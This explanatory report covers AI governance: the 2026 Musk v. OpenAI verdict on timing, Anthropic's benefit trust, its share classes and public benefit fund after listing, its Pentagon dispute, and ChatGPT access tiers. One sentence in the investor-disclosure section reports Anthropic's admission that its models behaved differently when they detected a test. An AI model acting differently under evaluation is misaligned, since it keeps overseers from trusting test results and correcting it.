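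Gonzalez Rogers decided the first point in Musk's favour before the trial. OpenAI argued that he had given up any legal interest by donating partly through donor-advised funds, accounts at Fidelity and Vanguard in which the money no longer belongs to the donor. She answered that the funds had sent the money where Musk told them to. She wrote that far fewer charitable trusts would be enforceable if donors who gave this way could not sue.

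Whether specific terms existed was a much closer question. When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk's best evidence dates from September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. He told the others either to do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave a similar assurance.

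In his private notes from that November, however, Brockman wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that if they became one three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

The notes make it hard to believe that Brockman was being candid with Musk. They are weaker evidence of a trust, because Musk had given most of his money before Brockman wrote them. They would have supported the fraud claims better, but those were no longer before the jury.

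The 2017 assurances help Musk most in his claim over the money he gave afterwards, just under $10 million towards OpenAI's rent after he left the board in February 2018. This was about a quarter of his total contributions. For the rest, he had to rely mainly on what the founders had agreed at the start. Of his two conditions, the open-source one was probably weaker, because the 2015 certificate promised open-sourcing only "when applicable" and Musk had agreed in a 2016 email that OpenAI need not share its science.

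Musk's own interest in a for-profit was awkward for him, but it did not by itself defeat his claim. He had wanted control of the for-profit that the founders discussed in 2017, and later proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". This suggests he did not think his gifts ruled out a commercial structure. But if the gifts had created a trust, it existed for the public's benefit, so he and Altman could not have cancelled it by agreeing on a new plan.

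OpenAI also pointed to xAI, the competing company Musk launched in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt telling jurors that they were there "because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI". Competing with OpenAI doesn't make Musk wrong about a breach of trust, but it gave jurors a reason to ask why he had waited to sue until he had a rival business.

### How much he gave and how much he sought

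Reports disagree about how much Musk gave OpenAI. The judge put his gifts at about $38 million, including $12.7 million in rent between 2016 and 2020. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives $44 million, and Fortune (2025) gives around $45 million. The highest figure may come from OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had raised "less than $45 million" from Musk, which is an upper limit, not a total. The judge's figure is the most reliable because she drew it from payment records that neither side disputed.

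The usual figure for the remedy, $134 billion, is the most that Musk sought from OpenAI and Microsoft together. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, calculated it by multiplying OpenAI's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) uses a higher figure without giving a calculation, so that figure may be rounded.

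In January 2026 Musk asked for the money to be paid to him, which would have left OpenAI's nonprofit owing him more than $100 billion, most of the value of its stake in the company. On April 7, three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and reverse the October 2025 restructuring.

In its response, OpenAI (2026) argued that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. If Musk kept the money, he would be taking it from the charity he said he was rescuing, but if he sent it to the charity, he would be asking for something that the charity itself or the state would normally have to seek.

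### Three weeks in Oakland

The trial opened on April 28. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split it into two phases. The jury would consider liability in the first, and she would decide on remedies in the second if necessary. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains that the jury was only advisory, so its verdict would not bind her.

Musk testified over three days. Jurors also heard from Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and former directors Toner and McCauley. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers spent hours on the board's 2023 dismissal of Altman, using it to attack his honesty.

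Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Molo told jurors that unless they believed Altman, the defendants could not win. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that no document or other witness supported Musk. Eddy exaggerated, since the 2017 emails support part of his account. But Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk and might have been expected to support him, did not back up his version of the founding commitments, The Next Web reported.

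### Why the claims came too late

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and had a unanimous verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Wazzan was testifying about remedies when a clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

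Musk had filed the case on August 5, 2024, after withdrawing a similar one from a state court. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates were therefore August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022, as The American Bazaar reported. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later, was November 14, 2021.

Under California's "discovery rule", the time limit for suing starts to run only when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to. Musk said he had not grasped what was happening until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies announced in January 2023. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. When Altman told Musk about the for-profit company in March 2019, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the details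 of the profit cap or about the nonprofit's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property.

OpenAI had better evidence on timing:

- Musk testified that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".
- Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018.
- In March 2019 Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
- In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

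Musk's 2020 comment is close to the accusation he made in court, and he wrote it almost a year before the earliest cut-off date. He may not have known every detail by then, but he knew enough to ask for them.

The claim against Microsoft also failed because it came too late. Microsoft had announced its first investment in 2019, and Musk had complained about its influence in 2020. The $10 billion investment was recent enough, but jurors evidently did not think it gave him a new claim. A timely claim might have had merit. In January the judge had ruled that a jury could find from the evidence that Microsoft knew of a breach. That evidence included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

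The October 2025 restructuring was a more recent event that Musk could challenge. He had asked the judge to block an early version of it, but did not amend his complaint when the final version went through. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified before the trial that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the October 2025 one. Musk did not ask the court to undo it until April 2026, after two attorneys general had reviewed it and investors had relied on it for months.

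### What the verdict left undecided

The jury answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, both about timing. The court did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken its terms, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly introduces the form as a finding that OpenAI did not breach Musk's trust.

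Both sides overstated their case after the verdict. Savitt called it "substantive" and said it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor, but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", which leaves out that jurors had rejected his account of when he learned about the conduct he called theft.

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the jury had decided a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, for example in the judge's instructions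 to jurors about when the time limit for suing starts to run. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. Even if Musk wins the appeal, he will probably still have to prove at a new trial that OpenAI breached a trust.

### Who can hold a charity to its promise

The Next Web says that the verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI laboratories can challenge a conversion. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue, but other judges don't have to follow her, and an appeals court may disagree. Her ruling also covers only donors who attached a purpose to their gifts. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, under a contract that stated his conditions, whereas Musk had emails and conversations. Donors who want to be able to enforce a laboratory's mission would be much better off putting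 their terms in a signed agreement.

Directors have more power while they serve. California law lets a director ask a court to remove another director, which a former director or a donor cannot do. But the directors who object most to a charity's course often leave. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Toner and McCauley left as part of the deal that brought Altman back in 2023.

An attorney general can enforce the charity's whole purpose, not just the terms of one gift, and can also seek a director's removal. Bonta, California's attorney general, declined to join Musk's suit and instead negotiated the October 2025 agreement, which did not publicly resolve Musk's accusation either.

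### Deadlines and gradual change

A deadline for suing works poorly when a promise erodes gradually. OpenAI became commercial in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued after the first step would have had to allege theft when the company had earned almost nothing and the nonprofit still controlled it, and a judge might well have found the case premature. But waiting for clearer proof risked a ruling that the wrong had begun too long ago.

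One solution would be to treat each major transfer of a charity's assets as a separate breach with its own deadline for suing. Donors could then challenge the latest transfer even if they had missed the deadline for the first. They would still find it hard to undo the earlier transfers it depended on.

There are good reasons to have a deadline for suing. Lawyers in Oakland were questioning witnesses about conversations from nearly a decade earlier, and memories that old are unreliable. Other people also make decisions based on what an organization has done. By 2024, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and employees had accepted shares as part of their pay. A court could have reversed the 2019 changes fairly easily in 2020, but doing so would have been harder by the time of the trial, when investors valued the company at $852 billion.

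A deadline also stops claimants from waiting to see whether an organization succeeds before suing. If OpenAI had failed, Musk would have had no fortune to claim. By suing after ChatGPT made OpenAI valuable, he could seek billions without having shared the risk of the years in between.

That concern applies much less to an attorney general, who has no personal claim to the money. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Bonta or his successor could in principle still challenge what OpenAI did in 2019. Bonta is unlikely to sue after accepting the 2025 restructuring, unless he finds that OpenAI misled him.

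## Anthropic's benefit trust, stock market listing and public benefit fund

Elon Musk could argue that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust. Nobody can bring a similar case against Anthropic, because it has never been a charity and its backers bought shares. Anthropic wrote its promise to benefit humanity into its certificate of incorporation and gave a separate trust the right to elect most of its directors. In October 2026 it set aside 5% of its shares for public purposes, and a month later it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The trust and the founders now share control of the board, and public shareholders have almost none.

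### Why the founders chose a public benefit corporation

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others who had worked at or with OpenAI. He later said it made more sense to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, while few laws or norms limited the companies building it. They also thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales too. Anthropic needed investors to do that, so it could not be a charity.

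Anthropic also had doubts about organizing as an ordinary company. As it explained in 2023, customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate the terms on which they deal with a company, but the general public can't. If a factory pollutes a river, the people downstream are harmed without having agreed to it. Anthropic expected AI's effects on outsiders, good and bad, to be larger than those of any earlier product. It therefore didn't want directors who answered only to stockholders.

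Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic created its trust to make directors accountable to someone besides stockholders.

In its certificate, Anthropic commits to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit, but it doesn't promise equal access, a share of the profits, published research or limits on concentrated power. Anthropic could charge prices that most of the world can't afford and still argue that humanity would benefit in the long run, for example from medicines its customers discover. It offers discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions, but the purpose clause doesn't oblige it to.

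### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The stock has no financial value, and the trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's benefit trust is legally a "purpose trust", so its trustees serve a stated purpose, the same one as Anthropic's, instead of particular people. Humanity is therefore not a beneficiary that could go to court if the trustees neglected it.

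Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after consulting the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed for its listing. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who left in 2024, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

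None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The criticism is fair, since Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety. But a global health executive and an economist may be quite a good choice for the promise of shared benefit.

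Under their 2023 agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

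### Did Anthropic keep to the timetable?

In 2021, Anthropic put an early version of the trust into its investment documents and planned for it to elect its first director in 2023. In 2023, Anthropic redesigned the trust and set out a gradual transfer of power. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, giving them a majority by 2027 at the latest.

The trust's first director, Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, did not join the board until 2024. But Anthropic met the final deadline more than a year early. By February 2026 it had enlarged the board to seven members, and the trust had the right to elect four of them. In April the trust filled its last seat by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

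In practice, the trust soon lost its majority. Kreps resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left the trust and the shareholders with three directors each. The certificate in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so for at least four months Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

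### Who can override the trust

The designers didn't want the trust to be too easy to dismantle, but they also expected to get some things wrong. In the 2023 version, the trustees could change the trust with the agreement of the stockholders, or of the board until the trust won its board majority. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew as the trust gained power.

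For three years the public couldn't check how high that majority was, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. It filed the agreement with its registration for the listing on October 26, 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Anthropic gave employees a new class of stock for limited votes of this kind. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overrule their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on at least some protections. But many of them also own ordinary shares and would lose money if the trust slowed the company down.

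Outside shareholders have very little power to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that investors who want to enforce it in court must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the offer price, that would take tens of billions of dollars. Suing the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with the public benefit requires only $2 million of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have broken it.

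### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the month the trust gained its right to four seats, Anthropic had to decide whether to stand by its usage policy, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, with which it had a contract for up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said that they had no plans for illegal surveillance, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

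Dario Amodei refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets. He also said that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this kind of surveillance. He did not object to most other military work.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. The label could also have forced companies that sell to the military to stop using Claude. Anthropic's chief financial officer told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

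Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling gave Anthropic a right to set terms for the military, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude.

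OpenAI signed its own agreement on February 28, letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. But OpenAI said it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. After criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI added wording against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

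OpenAI kept more control than Google did in April, but its terms on weapons mostly follow existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to legal uses.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis includes the clash among his examples of Anthropic setting rules for its industry (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). It is the clearest case of a leading AI company risking serious money over a limit it had set itself. Amodei couldn't have known in February how the decision would turn out, so the risk was real even though the damage seems to have been bearable. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second.

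The case is weaker evidence for the trust, because Amodei made the decision and there is no public sign that trustees had to press him. PBC status gave the board legal protection to accept the loss, though an ordinary company's directors could probably also have defended it as a way to protect the brand.

### Who holds the votes after the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that the company raised about $117 billion after costs, including proceeds from a private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic now has five classes of stock, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

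| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | None |
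| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders would choose all three even if every public shareholder voted the other way. Anthropic says in the filing that public shareholders generally can't affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

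The founders keep this power however many ordinary shares they sell or give away, and new share issues don't dilute it. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' power ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then move to staggered three-year terms, so outsiders would need longer to take over the shareholder-elected seats. The trust's share has no end date.

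The trust elects the other four directors. Ortutay reports that it chooses three outright. It nominates the fourth, who could cast the deciding vote, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies that have a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption, which allows a founder to sit on the committee, because of the trust, which is meant to check the founders.

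The founders can't take control of the board on their own either, because the trust nominates the seventh director and they can only refuse its candidates. Each side needs some cooperation from the other to get a majority, so the trust has much less power over the board than it seemed to have in 2023.

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the offering, before the underwriters bought their extra shares. Neither has a general vote. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it helped bring Altman back because it controlled the computers. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

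### Who could delay a profitable model

Suppose that Anthropic has finished a model that customers are waiting for, and its safety staff want three more months of testing.

If Dario Amodei agrees to wait, he is well protected. Investors could sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace the board, and a court would probably accept an informed decision to put safety ahead of one quarter's sales. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of public benefit corporations must weigh other interests against those of stockholders.

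Anthropic could also afford the delay. It has about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year from October 2026, or nearly $18 billion a quarter. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion in cash before the listing, and it has raised $117 billion since, so it could make a quarter's payments many times over without any new sales. The delay would cost more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the longer term, nearly all on computing and infrastructure.

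If Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees object, he and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on the risks under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. The trustees can't overrule them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

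The trustees would have to work through the board. A safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, could demand answers. The board could order a delay or dismiss Amodei if four of the seven directors agreed. If the founders' three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. The trustees could replace three of these directors for hesitating, but they would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the fourth, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

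As an exception, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report explicitly if the company wants to go ahead mainly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This is close to a veto, and it applies when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. But the requirement is in a policy, not the certificate, and Sharma asks who would make sure that managers obtained the approvals before release.

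In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI has a clearer rule, since its nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic's structure mostly protects managers who want to be careful and would be slow to restrain any who didn't.

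The one real example fits the easier case. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders describe holding back its most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They present this as the company's own choice, so the decision didn't test what the trust could do against an unwilling chief executive.

### What Anthropic told investors about the mission

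Anthropic warns investors on the first page of its prospectus that its directors have to consider more than stockholders' returns. It justifies giving its founders extra votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has also promised to keep Claude free of advertising, a source of income that rivals use.

These statements are unusually direct for a company selling shares. They would make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic had hidden its priorities. But they don't specify how much profit Anthropic would give up or how to measure whether humanity has benefited.

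Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. He reports that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did the same. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If its managers believe that, they would see a long delay to this work as a threat to the company's survival, which is a much harder sacrifice than three months of sales.

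The experts Ortutay interviewed think the structure leaves Anthropic a lot of leeway to judge its own success. Sarah Kreps, of Cornell University, worries that people in Silicon Valley are so sure they are doing good that they may not ask the right questions. She also expects competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions to test Anthropic's resolve.

Gadinis is more optimistic about openness. He told Ortutay that the trust can influence the company only "up to a point", in her words, but that a listed company faces constant questions from investors and has good reasons to answer them. In his article, he praises Anthropic for writing rules and explaining its decisions, and finds it weakest at monitoring itself. The filing supports this criticism, since Anthropic admits in it that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it doesn't monitor all the ways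 customers run them. If the company doesn't fully know what its products do, its directors will struggle to judge whether humanity is better off.

Frazier calls the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five trustees. *Popular AI* objects that a small group decides who may use Claude and for what. Both points apply even if everyone is honest. The founders have protected the mission from investors by keeping power for themselves and for trustees, the first of whom their company picked. Someone who fears concentrated power more than short-term profit could reasonably prefer a company that outsiders can vote to change.

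### The Public Benefit Fund

Before October 2026, Anthropic had no formal way to share its wealth with the public, apart from donations by its founders and staff. On October 18, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5% of the company's shares. The fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and thought bolder steps might be necessary.

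By the time it filed for its listing eight days later, Anthropic had transferred 846,840,960 Class N shares to the fund. At the $83 offer price they were worth $70.3 billion. Divided among everyone on Earth, that would be between $8 and $9 a person, so the fund could change the lives of particular groups but couldn't by itself share AI's wealth with all of humanity. The fund would also have to sell its shares to distribute that money, and a sale of that size would probably lower the price.

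The fund's stake can grow if Anthropic's value rises. In its announcement, Anthropic said the board could add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This wording is ambiguous. If every increase is measured against the original baseline, the first thresholds are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times that baseline. If each increase is measured from the previous threshold, they are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline.

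The registration statement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), says the board may add up to 2% each time the share price rises "50% above the prior share price milestone", starting from the offer price. The milestones therefore compound. Because they depend on the share price rather than the value of the whole company, Anthropic can't reach one just by issuing more stock. To exclude brief spikes, the closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it.

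Suppose, for example, that Anthropic has 17 billion shares, that the fund holds 850 million of them, and that nobody sells or issues any other shares. At the first milestone, the board could issue the fund 340 million new shares, which is 2% of 17 billion. The fund would then own 1.19 billion of 17.34 billion shares, slightly less than 7% because the total has also grown.

| Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of that stake | Value if the board adds nothing |
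|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 1 | 5.0% | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 6.9% | $148 billion | $106 billion |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 8.7% | $287 billion | $159 billion |
| $280.13 | 3.375 | 10.5% | $530 billion | $238 billion |

The difference between the two readings becomes large if Anthropic is very successful. By the time the share price reached three times the offer price, the board could have added shares twice under the actual rule, compared with four times under a fixed baseline. At ten times the offer price, it could have added them five times instead of 18.

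Other shareholders would give up little, since each addition dilutes them by about 2%, and only after their shares have gained 50%. The fund resembles a mild windfall clause in that the public's part grows with the company's success. But a company that signs a windfall clause owes the money, while Anthropic's board can decline every addition.

### Who controls the fund

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity can't easily invest in a business or pay people who aren't in need, so the flexibility has some value.

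It also means that the shares have not left Anthropic. Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out. According to Token Runner, the fund may donate, transfer or sell the shares, and for accounting purposes they don't count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Anthropic promised in the announcement not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, but didn't repeat that promise in the registration statement.

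The OpenAI Foundation has also had trouble with independence, but its assets are legally dedicated to charity, and two attorneys general can sue if its directors misuse them. No outside official has a similar duty to protect Anthropic's fund. If the company ran short of money, its directors would have to weigh the fund's purpose against shareholders' interests, as they do in other decisions. They could probably defend keeping the shares, or even selling them to pay for research they thought would benefit humanity.

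It isn't clear whether shareholders approved the fund. Anthropic's announcement made the 5% subject to a shareholder vote, but Token Runner found no mention of one in the registration statement.

Anthropic compares the fund with the awards that other technology companies give executives when the share price rises, and says it is "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. The comparison is reasonable. No law required Anthropic to give up anything, and a stake worth $70 billion is far more than most companies ever give away. But the public has no claim on the fund's shares, whereas an executive with such an award has a contract and can sue if the company doesn't pay.

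### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Some reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), describe the pledge as 80% of their wealth, but Anthropic refers to their equity.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. If all seven fulfil their pledges, they will give away about $112 billion at that price, which is more than the fund holds. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their donations, which cost it $541 million in 2025.

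Anthropic says that the fund and all these pledges together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. It hasn't published a breakdown. The fund accounts for 5%, about a quarter of the total, and the founders' pledges come to about 8% by Lichtenberg's figures. That leaves about 7% for employees' pledges and the company's match.

Under the private pledges, founders and employees choose their own causes without having to consult the public. But if they give the shares to registered charities, the money must legally be used for charitable purposes and the donors can't take it back. In that sense, the pledges could end up more secure than the company's official fund.

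The founders could give away 98% of their stock and still choose three directors, because their votes come from the single Class F share. This removes one reason to delay giving. The people with the most power over Anthropic could also eventually have a fairly small financial stake in it, which is what the trust was designed to achieve for its trustees.

Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. It could make the promise much firmer by moving the shares to an independent charity, or by giving people outside the company a say in how the fund spends its money.

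## Who gets access to the most capable models

Even a fund as large as Anthropic's is small when divided among everyone on Earth, so most people who gain from AI will gain by using it. OpenAI made the largest promise about access in June 2026, when it set itself the goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Six months later ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, but more than nine in ten did not pay, and the free plan did not include the model that OpenAI's president thinks may be AGI.

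### What OpenAI promised

"Built for broad benefit", the June plan by Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sets three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy and to provide a personal AGI. OpenAI gave a rough date for the first, expecting AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. It gave no date, price, minimum capability or amount of use for the personal AGI. Because the personal AGI is only a goal, OpenAI could take decades to deliver it without breaking a promise.

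OpenAI had come closer to a commitment five days earlier, when it wrote in its policy agenda that it was "committed to making our technology freely and safely accessible". But it can keep that promise by offering any model for free, even if that model is far less capable than its best one.

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which changed ordinary life as it spread. They acknowledge that electricity's benefits reached people unevenly, but they leave out how the United States closed the gap. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms still had no power, because private utilities couldn't make money running lines to them. Cheap federal loans to rural cooperatives paid for much of the expansion that followed. AI is easier to extend, since billions of people already own phones, but a company still has little commercial reason to run its most expensive models for people who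 can't pay.

OpenAI may already have the AGI it wants to give everyone. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. If he is right, the main remaining obstacles to giving everyone a personal AGI are cost and safety.

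### What free and paying users get

OpenAI sells ChatGPT in several tiers. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which run to the end of October, and its help pages.

| Plan | US price a month | Model for ordinary chats | Access to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing, with advertising | GPT-6 Luna | None |
| Go | $8 at its US launch, with advertising | GPT-6 Luna | None |
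| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | In Work and Codex, the tools for longer tasks and programming |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol | In Work, Codex and the most powerful chat setting |

ChatGPT's free plan is now fairly close to the paid ones for everyday questions. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats, explaining that "access shapes opportunity", but kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with that summer's free model than with an older model, and 68% less common with the subscribers' model. Free users would therefore have seen a faulty answer about 19% more often than subscribers did.

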